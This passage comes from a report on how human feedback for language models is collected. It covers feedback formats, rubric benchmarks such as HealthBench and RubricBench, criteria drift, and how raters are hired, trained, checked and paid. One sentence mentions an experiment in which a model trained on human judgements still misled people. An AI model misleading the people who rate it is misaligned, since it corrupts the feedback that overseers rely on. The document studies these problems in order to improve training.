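| Marked passage | "Give 780 in four hours" is an error | A reward model learns to penalise passages like this one |
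| Critique | "The sum is right, but start with about 150, because a fast correction is dangerous" | The model revises its answer, and developers train it on the revision |
| Answers to a model's questions | She would not accept the full dose even with close monitoring | The model uses her replies as a description of what she wants |
| Rubric | Correct formula: yes. Safe first dose: no | The points for each criterion add up to a reward |

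In the first five formats, the rater has to know or work out that the dose is dangerous. With a rubric, the person who wrote it may already have made that difficult judgement for her. If one criterion is whether the answer recommends about 150, the rater only has to look for the number.

Comparing two answers generally demands the least of a rater, because she doesn't need a fixed standard. But the result depends on the alternative. If one answer recommends 780 and the other recommends 1,000, the first wins and the reward model learns to prefer it, even if 780 is also wrong. A numerical rating avoids this problem, but the rater has to mean the same thing by "2" all week. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can assign a value to one.

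A rater who marks passages must also find where the answer goes wrong. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had raters mark irrelevant, false and missing information in long answers, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. A language model trained with these reward models did better than one trained on overall preferences. In the bicarbonate answer, this method could penalise the dose without penalising the correct calculation. Omissions are harder to mark, because a missing warning has no words to highlight. A 2025 method called Text2Grad combines marking with critiques by linking each written criticism to the words it concerns and adjusting the model's behaviour on those words.

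In a critique, the rater explains what is wrong with an answer and, ideally, how to correct it. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed a way to train on critiques in 2022 and 2023. A person criticises an answer, the model writes several revisions, and another step selects the revision that best follows the criticism. The developers then train the model on the selected revisions. For summaries, using both critiques and comparisons worked better than using either alone. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project (2025) trained one model on human critiques to criticise new answers, and another on human edits to revise them.

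A model can also ask the questions. Belinda Li and colleagues (2023) had language models interview people about their preferences, such as which articles they wanted recommended. The replies were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples people produced on their own, and the interviews took no more mental effort. Interviews help a rater who would recognise an important case but wouldn't think of it herself. They also give the model some influence over what she considers. CollabLLM (2025) applies the idea to ordinary conversations by rewarding a model for questions that lead to a better result several turns later.

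None of these experiments compared all six formats with the same raters and answers, so they can't show which format is best overall.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* tested two of the formats against each other: comparing answers and scoring them with a rubric. Practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three answers to each task, at quality levels the researchers set through its instructions. Comparing took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring.

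Comparing also recovered the intended order much better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for rubric scores, but this large gap comes from combining many judgements. The gap between single judgements was smaller, with comparisons putting the better answer first 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. The lawyers made about 51 comparisons per task, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if spread evenly. A majority of 17 independent judgements is right 93% of the time if each is right 67% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time. A developer who buys one judgement per pair should therefore expect a much smaller benefit from comparisons than the correlations suggest.

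The result may also reflect these particular rubrics more than rubrics in general. Legal experts wrote them before these answers existed, and the criteria may not have covered what the researchers changed. AI judges showed the same pattern as the lawyers, so the lawyers' lack of practice with rubrics probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Rubrics written for each case were more reliable than general rating scales in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), which tested doctors and two AI systems on simulated consultations. In ten scenarios, two patient actors each went through the same case. Total rubric scores ranked the doctors and the systems in nearly the same order with both actors, with a rank correlation of 0.92. General five-point scales for explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns had poor reliability. Part of the rubrics'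 advantage may come from adding up more judgements, because a total over many criteria averages out some of the errors that affect a single scale.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known set of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well models handle health questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria in all, each specific to a conversation. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content that an answer should avoid. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

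points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points available

Suppose a physician gives 5 points for calculating the bicarbonate deficit correctly, 3 for advising a partial correction first, and −4 for recommending the full dose at once. An answer that calculates the deficit correctly but recommends the full dose at once earns the 5, misses the 3 and loses 4, so it scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8, or 12.5%.

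The score depends heavily on how many points each criterion is worth. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for the bicarbonate question, written by a model using the reference answer, with six positive criteria worth 22 points in total and one negative criterion worth −1. The flawed answer gets 5 points for the formula and 3 for using the patient's data, and loses 1 for not mentioning the danger of correcting too fast. By the HealthBench formula it scores 7/22, or 32%. An answer that said only "give about 150 in the first four hours" would get at most 5/22, or 23%. The dangerous answer therefore scores higher, although a doctor comparing the two would presumably choose the safe one. Each criterion is reasonable, but together they reward showing one's work more than getting the dose right.

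Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a particular HealthBench criterion. Two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians judged 77% of the criteria to be met, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is therefore roughly 0.38 on Cohen's kappa.

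HealthBench's own measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" judgements. Random guessing at the right overall rate would score about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, checked 3,000 of the graded examples. The physicians scored 0.68 against one another, and GPT-4.1, the AI judge, scored 0.71 against the physicians. The AI judge therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, though it could still share their errors.

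Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular combination of physician, answer and criterion, or from inconsistency. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The three psychiatrists described earlier did differ in strictness, but here a course that taught everyone to be equally strict would probably achieve little.

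Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that developers could address. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. But even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test with Chinese physicians, reports that hard cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or a limit on medication. One physician may give credit for what an answer implies, while another wants it stated.

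These figures also leave out disagreement about the criteria themselves. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis applied 34 criteria that they had been given, so we can see how consistently they applied them, but not whether they would have chosen the same ones or given them the same points. This matters because the points can decide which answer wins, as the bicarbonate rubric shows.

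### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Their 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge scored them against that question's rubric. These scores replaced those of a reward model. The judge could either mark each criterion separately and add up the weights, or read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. The single overall score worked better. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed sums can be brittle. This fits the bicarbonate example, where an AI judge that read the whole rubric might well detect that the dose was dangerous.

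In one experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the AI judge used to score answers during training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

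Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' if the model could see a good answer when writing them. The physicians' rubrics even had an advantage, because the test used rubrics from the same physicians. But the researchers give no margin of error for these scores, and a difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

Human expertise still mattered, since rubrics made without a reference answer did worse, but experts didn't have to write the rubrics themselves. A model trained directly to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%, the lowest in the comparison. An expert who finds it hard to list criteria may therefore be able to contribute by writing a good answer, from which a model can extract the criteria.

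In a separate test, removing either the pitfall criteria or the importance labels from the model-written rubrics made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without the criteria that described pitfalls, and 38.8% without the labels for how important each criterion was. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because predicting an answer's likely errors takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. If so, experts might add most by describing how answers go wrong.

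In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for human-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had people write a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. Many criteria covered things the request only implied, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors. When AI judges used these lists instead of writing their own, they picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often. Giving the models more computing time to write criteria didn't close the gap.

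The pairs were unusually hard, which helps explain the large gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which its faults lay in the reasoning. Without a rubric, AI judges and reward models were right only 40% to 50% of the time. The models also had to write their criteria without a reference answer. Model-written rubrics did worse under that condition in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment too, so the two results are compatible. A model seems able to turn a good answer into criteria, but it is worse at working out from the request alone what an expert would want.

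Later methods try to improve the model-written rubrics. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts several rubrics, chooses the one that best separates example answers, adds criteria for faults it has missed, and removes shallow ones. Across five tests, its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. The researchers work for a company, Handshake AI. The reported comparison is with other automatic methods, so it doesn't show that experts are no longer needed. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics resembled the physicians' more closely when the models first saw rubrics for similar questions. Resemblance is a weaker test than matching scores, though, because two differently worded rubrics can rank answers in the same order.

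Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Criteria change as people grade

The rubrics described so far require their author to know in advance what a good answer needs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) doubt that people can fully know this before seeing any answers. They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a model's outputs automatically.

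In EvalGen, a developer starts by writing criteria, asking GPT-4 to suggest some, or grading at least five outputs. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades. It also reports how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly reject.

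Nine people who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to check how well GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people had decided that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. One of these two also said twice that they had graded an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought it was really bad.

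People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. One participant said of a criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Asked whether the tool's chosen checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with individual ratings ranging from 1 to 6. The researchers think people gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria.

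The study shows that drift happens, but not that the later criteria were better. It had nine volunteers, nearly all working on the same task, and no independent standard for a good criterion. The changes may also have differed in kind. Someone who adds a criterion after finding a new fault has probably learned something, but someone who relaxes "all" to "most" because the model often breaks the rule may be lowering the standard to fit the model.

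### Learning or overfitting?

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues raise this second possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). People who write criteria after seeing a few outputs could overfit to those outputs, as a machine learning model does when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere.

The researchers interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Each person read a request, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same task.

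The experts wrote detailed criteria before seeing any answer. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. But the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they saw the answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. They also added criteria in response to specific mistakes. After an answer recommended several diets for losing weight, one dietitian added that the answer should not include the paleo diet.

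The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in the answers. After reading an answer that told a student to multiply both sides of an equation by 4, one model made this a criterion, which could penalise a good answer that solves the equation differently. Experts' and models' criteria sometimes contradicted each other. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the steps that followed.

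People's criteria also became more similar after they had all seen the same answers. They may all have noticed the same real virtues and faults, or the same three examples may have narrowed everyone's view. Szymanski and colleagues leave this question open and didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better scores.

Seeing a model's answers may help experts discover what they want, or it may lead them to overfit their criteria to that model. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of experts the same request but answers from different models. The groups should end up with similar criteria if the answers help them discover what they want, and with criteria that reflect the habits of the model they saw if they are overfitting. Both groups could then score answers from a third model, and the researchers could compare those scores with an independent standard, such as errors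 planted in the answers.

### Grade, write criteria, grade again

Until somebody runs such a test, a developer can guard against both problems with a procedure that draws on the two studies:

1. An expert writes down what she is sure a good answer needs before she sees any answers. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this so that the answers don't narrow her view.
2. She grades a varied sample by overall quality and notes what is wrong with the bad answers. One of the EvalGen participants thought people should look at 20 examples or more before choosing criteria.
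3. She writes or revises the rubric.
4. She grades the sample again with the rubric, along with new answers from a different model.

She needs to grade a second time because her standard may have changed since the first. The second grading also tests the rubric. If she gave the answer with the dangerous dose a thumbs down but the rubric ranks it above the safe one, either a criterion is missing or the points are wrong. The new answers show whether the criteria work beyond the examples they came from.

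*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) automated part of this procedure for scientific writing. The first rubrics scored a model's text above text by expert authors. A second model then repeatedly revised the scoring instructions, using examples the instructions had ranked wrongly. On papers not used for revision, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.8 points in the experts'. One of the faults this exposed was that criteria rewarded sections for restating material from across the paper, which experts left out on purpose. The method assumes that the experts' text is better, so it can only be as good as the examples a developer chooses.

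### Working backwards from choices

A developer who already has thousands of comparisons can try to infer the criteria behind them. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to propose principles that might explain people's choices. It groups similar principles, keeps those that predict the choices best, and checks how many choices a model can reproduce from this short list. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025), first uses a neural network to find features that differ between the two answers in each comparison, then estimates which of these features predict the choice. It found that visitors to the comparison site LMArena tended to vote against answers that refused a request.

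In a related method, a model writes a new rubric for each request. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The researchers then trained a model to write rubrics whose scores matched the experts' preferences. In 65.7% of new pairs, the rubrics favoured the report that people preferred.

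Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The paper treats this as a practical upper limit, which would put the rubrics close to the best possible result, but this is true only under one explanation of the disagreement. Suppose the test label is the majority view of the three experts. If the experts have a clear view on some pairs and guess on the rest, even a perfect rubric would match the majority only 71.4% of the time. But the rubrics could still improve a great deal if each expert makes independent mistakes on about 17% of all pairs. Two experts would then also agree 71.4% of the time, but a rubric that always found the better report would match the majority 92% of the time.

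Criteria inferred from raters' choices also reflect their mistakes. If raters are impressed by calculations and miss dangerous doses, the method may infer that a good medical answer contains a long calculation. The raters might not defend this rule, and the last section gave reasons to doubt that they would know they were following it. But the developer can show them the rule and ask whether they agree with it. If they reject it, she has probably found a systematic error, and she can use the comparisons that follow the rule as training examples.

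### How much a written rule leaves open

Even a good list of principles doesn't decide every case. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters to judges, who have discretion where the law is unclear or two rules conflict. A rater has the same discretion when principles favour different answers, or when none of them favours either. A principle of giving direct, useful answers might favour the bicarbonate answer with a definite dose, while a principle of avoiding harm counts against it. If the written principles don't rank the two, the rater has to decide which matters more. Buyl and colleagues warn that raters may use this discretion arbitrarily, and that a model trained on their choices may not learn to use it as they did.

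More specific criteria reduce a rater's discretion, but perhaps not by much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

Specific wording can also make a rubric worse. A rater with no medical training can check whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, but she would have to fail an answer that recommended a different, equally safe dose. The criterion "recommends a safe first dose" would let that answer pass, but only a rater who knows which doses are safe could apply it.

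## How companies select, train and check raters

Even a detailed rubric leaves some decisions to the rater, so companies also have to select raters, train them and check their work. Some companies have published parts of their procedures, and journalists have learned about others from raters and internal documents. These sources are much better evidence of what companies do than of whether it works.

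### Published instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. Applicants took a screening test, and OpenAI chose among them partly by how often their labels matched its researchers' own. Those hired went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

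OpenAI also improved one of its questions. It first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, which meant speculating about how somebody might use it. The company replaced this with questions about the output itself, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Raters probably needed less skill to answer these.

The instructions also determine what a label means. OpenAI asked raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in the training data but not in the final tests, even by the same careful rater.

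Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, has published a sample guideline for its clients called *Example RLHF guidelines*. The rater writes a prompt in her own field, ranks the model's responses and explains her ranking. Because she wrote the prompt, she knows what she meant, whereas OpenAI's raters often had to guess what a stranger meant. She ranks by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. This leaves open whether a slightly more helpful answer should beat a much more accurate one, so one rater might apply the order strictly while another treats it as rough weights. Raters must explain such trade-offs, so a reviewer can at least see how each of them understood the rule.

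Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results are far longer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that they reached 182 pages in September 2025, when Google added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The guidelines have separate sections for cases as narrow as dictionary and encyclopedia results (Google, 2025). The rules change slowly. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) lists only four earlier updates since December 2022, and Google told the site that the latest one didn't change its rating guidance.

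These ratings also have a different use from preference comparisons. Google (2023) explains that raters help it evaluate its ranking systems, but their ratings don't directly influence ranking. A rater's mistake could still mislead an engineer about whether a change worked.

### From application to removal

On many newer platforms, an AI avatar interviews applicants by video. According to bianet, a Turkish news site that spoke to raters in 2026, the software assesses the technical depth of an applicant's answers and also notes filler words and words per minute. Fluent speech may have little to do with spotting an error, such as a wrong dose, in a written answer. In the first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood*, an AI recruiter asked the writer's opinion of some mediocre AI-written paragraphs about a soldier, which is closer to the work raters do. The writer also spent 20 unpaid hours on tests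 before getting a first contract.

Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. But how much selection improves accuracy depends on how well the test predicts accuracy. Suppose applicants' accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If a company takes the top 2% on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.1 with accuracy, its hires will on average be about 2 points more accurate than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.5, the company could accept half of all applicants and still gain about 3 points. To find the correlation, it would have to compare raters' test scores with their later accuracy.

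New raters then read the guidelines and, on some projects, practise on gold items. The PLLuM and MENLO projects described earlier required raters to reach a set score before they could start. Other raters have to train repeatedly. In 2025 a writer in The Spinoff described quitting AI work late one night, in the middle of "yet another unpaid training". Raters who aren't paid for training have good reason to finish it as fast as possible.

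Senior raters then check the work. In Stagecraft, an OpenAI project, freelancers write realistic tasks based on their own occupations. The data company Handshake AI reviews each submission twice and OpenAI reviews it a third time before using it, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Three reviews should catch many mistakes, but the third adds little if all the reviewers overlook the same things.

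A company can also mix gold items, which have known answers, into the ordinary work and remove raters who score badly on them. This works well if the answers are based on something firmer than opinion, such as a test that a program fails. If the answers come from senior raters, gold items reward people for guessing what those senior raters think.

Suppose 10% of the official answers to a set of gold comparisons are wrong. A rater who relies on her own judgement and is right 85% of the time will match the official answer on 78% of the comparisons. A second rater, who has studied the reviewers' habits, matches it on 95% but is right on only 86%. A company that removes everyone below 80% agreement will keep the second rater and dismiss the first, although the two are almost equally accurate.

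This makes the company's combined judgements less accurate. The majority judgement of three raters like the first is right about 94% of the time if their errors are independent, compared with only about 89% for three raters like her colleague, who repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Large crowds of low-paid workers used to do much of the labelling. Fortune (2023) reported pay as low as a dollar an hour and doubted that such pay would make workers dedicated enough to apply complex instructions. Scale AI began with a large pool of contractors who labelled text and images, but according to Fortune (2025) it gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees.

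*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, describes one of these specialists, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions based on real cases, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor, and steps in when an answer could mislead or alarm someone. Mercor's experts grade responses against rubrics they wrote after consulting others in their field, so the same person may both set the standard and apply it.

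Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, 2026). One of its listings offers up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry. Generalists who check AI search results for errors get $50, and need strong writing and reasoning skills and a "quality-obsessed mindset". Mercor may pay psychiatrists more simply to match the higher wages they could earn in a clinic, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies value knowledge of a subject more than skill at judging.

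PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that the company pays experts more than $1 million a day. At $105 an hour, $1 million buys about 9,500 hours of work. CNN reports that tens of thousands of experts work with Mercor. If 20,000 people shared those hours equally, each would work less than half an hour a day. Some work much more, including a screenwriter who told CBS News that she works 30 hours a week, but many of the others probably rate too little to get much practice.

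Even with better experts, a company still has to decide whose taste a model should follow. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody said that what people find funny varies from place to place, so the project needed experts who understood humour in different regions.

Raters also do very different jobs. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan, a journalist who worked for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, says she used many of her professional skills to check sources and correct unnatural phrasing. Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, says in the same piece, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all." The Communications Workers of America, a union, argues that companies must treat data workers as skilled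 workers if they want safer and better AI. The union has an interest in this conclusion, and its argument is more convincing for work like Khan's than for work like Osborne's.

### What raters say about their conditions

Many raters say they don't get the training or time that the published procedures imply. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises The Guardian's interviews with raters. One complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Some had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge. The SlashGear writer had done similar work for several companies and also found the time too short.

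A communications expert whom bianet calls Victoria worked on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and raters lost pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, and her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. Some posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that a single badly rated task could get them removed.

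People with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, and non-disclosure agreements discourage others from talking, so these accounts can't show how common such conditions are. Another rater, for the Russian company Yandex, had a stable team and trusted its leaders for two years, until an email ended the project without notice. When raters of Google's products complained about their treatment in 2025, Google replied that its contractor GlobalLogic and GlobalLogic's subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

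Still, these conditions could plausibly make feedback worse. A rater can see in seconds that one answer is longer and better laid out than another, but may need ten minutes to check a citation. If she doesn't have that long, she will probably judge by length and layout. If most hurried raters do the same, their ratings will be biased towards long answers. Withholding pay for overruns makes this worse, because raters who check carefully then earn less than those who don't.

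More time may not be enough, though. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned from unhurried judgements still misled people.

Changing rules also cause problems for raters. OpenAI's Project Lily employs people to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge, among other things, whether the replies are patronising or flattering. The guidelines allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", because it isn't a chef. One reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026).

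If a project's guidelines favour short answers in March and thorough ones in April, a rater who follows them perfectly will seem to contradict herself if she judges the same pair in both months. A reward model trained on all her labels will learn a mixture of the two rules. The developer can avoid this by storing the version of the guidelines with each judgement, and may otherwise blame the rater for the developer's own change to the guidelines.

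Fear of removal could also affect judgements. A rater who is right 85% of the time has a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 tasks. If she might lose her job over one mistake, it makes sense for her to give the answer she thinks the reviewer wants, even when she believes it is wrong.

### Raters who let a chatbot judge

Some raters save time by asking a chatbot to do the work. Fortune reported in 2023 that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were doing this, and by 2026 the practice had reached better-paid projects. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs over it. One contractor admitted using AI and said, "I just needed a little boost". Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects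 can include more than ten thousand people.

Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Reviewers on these projects look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast. Their instructions forbid AI detection software as unreliable and bar reviewers from using AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate. Reviewers must also keep secret why they suspect a rater, because raters who knew the signs could hide them. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it means that an honest rater who comes under suspicion never learns why.

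If cheating were rare, many of the people accused by even excellent reviewers would be innocent. The five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged only 3% of human articles. If reviewers were as good as them and 5% of submissions came from chatbots, 38% of the submissions they flagged would be honest work. A rater's short comment also contains fewer clues than an article. Cox reports that reviewers have to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, which should help, except when an honest rater writes like a chatbot.

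The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how many raters use AI. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), based on interviews by New Scientist, describes a rater it calls Alice, who said that only the most careless get caught because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another rater broke the rules himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. Software took screenshots of raters' screens at random moments, and when he looked at them he sometimes saw ChatGPT open in another tab. A third rater began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income.

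A check of that sort might remove slips and leave the judgement to the rater. But if she pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer gets a model's judgement while believing that a person has made an independent check. The model's judgement could be better than hers, since CriticGPT found more planted bugs than experienced programmers did. If two of the three raters on a panel copy the same chatbot, they outvote the third, and the chatbot's verdict becomes the panel's. Any bias in that model then enters the training data as if people had approved it.

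Many people worry that models deteriorate when they train on AI-written text, which researchers call model collapse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. That is somewhat reassuring for projects in which raters write conversations for a model to imitate, but much less so for preference comparisons. If 90% of the labels come from a chatbot that favours long answers, the other 10% won't stop a reward model from learning to favour them too.

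Deliberate sabotage may do less damage. Another contractor told Cox that they had sometimes chosen at random or picked the worst output on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. They are probably right. If one rater in 300 always picks the worse answer, the measured preferences shrink by less than 1%. A developer who estimates raters' error rates could also spot a rater who is nearly always wrong much more easily than a group who agree because they use the same chatbot.

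### Do selection and training improve the labels?

In their published documents, OpenAI, Mercor and Google explain what they ask of raters but don't show that better selection or training led to more accurate labels or better models. The companies probably have much of the information needed to check this, including raters' entry test scores and their later work.

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired two groups of raters from the same sources but gave only one group a screening test. The unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters, 77% of the time compared with 73%. The test may still have been useful, because OpenAI had used it to find people who were sensitive to harm and to different groups' preferences, and such people may disagree more. The unscreened raters supplied no training data, so nobody could compare a model trained on their labels with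 one trained on the screened raters' labels.

OpenAI tested whether it mattered which of the screened raters supplied the labels. It divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So it mattered fairly little which of these raters OpenAI used, though all of them had passed the same test.

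A company that keeps only the raters who pass its entry test can't know whether the people it turned away would have done any worse. To learn more, it could hire some applicants who fail the test and compare them with the raters who passed, as the training trial proposed earlier would compare trained and untrained raters.
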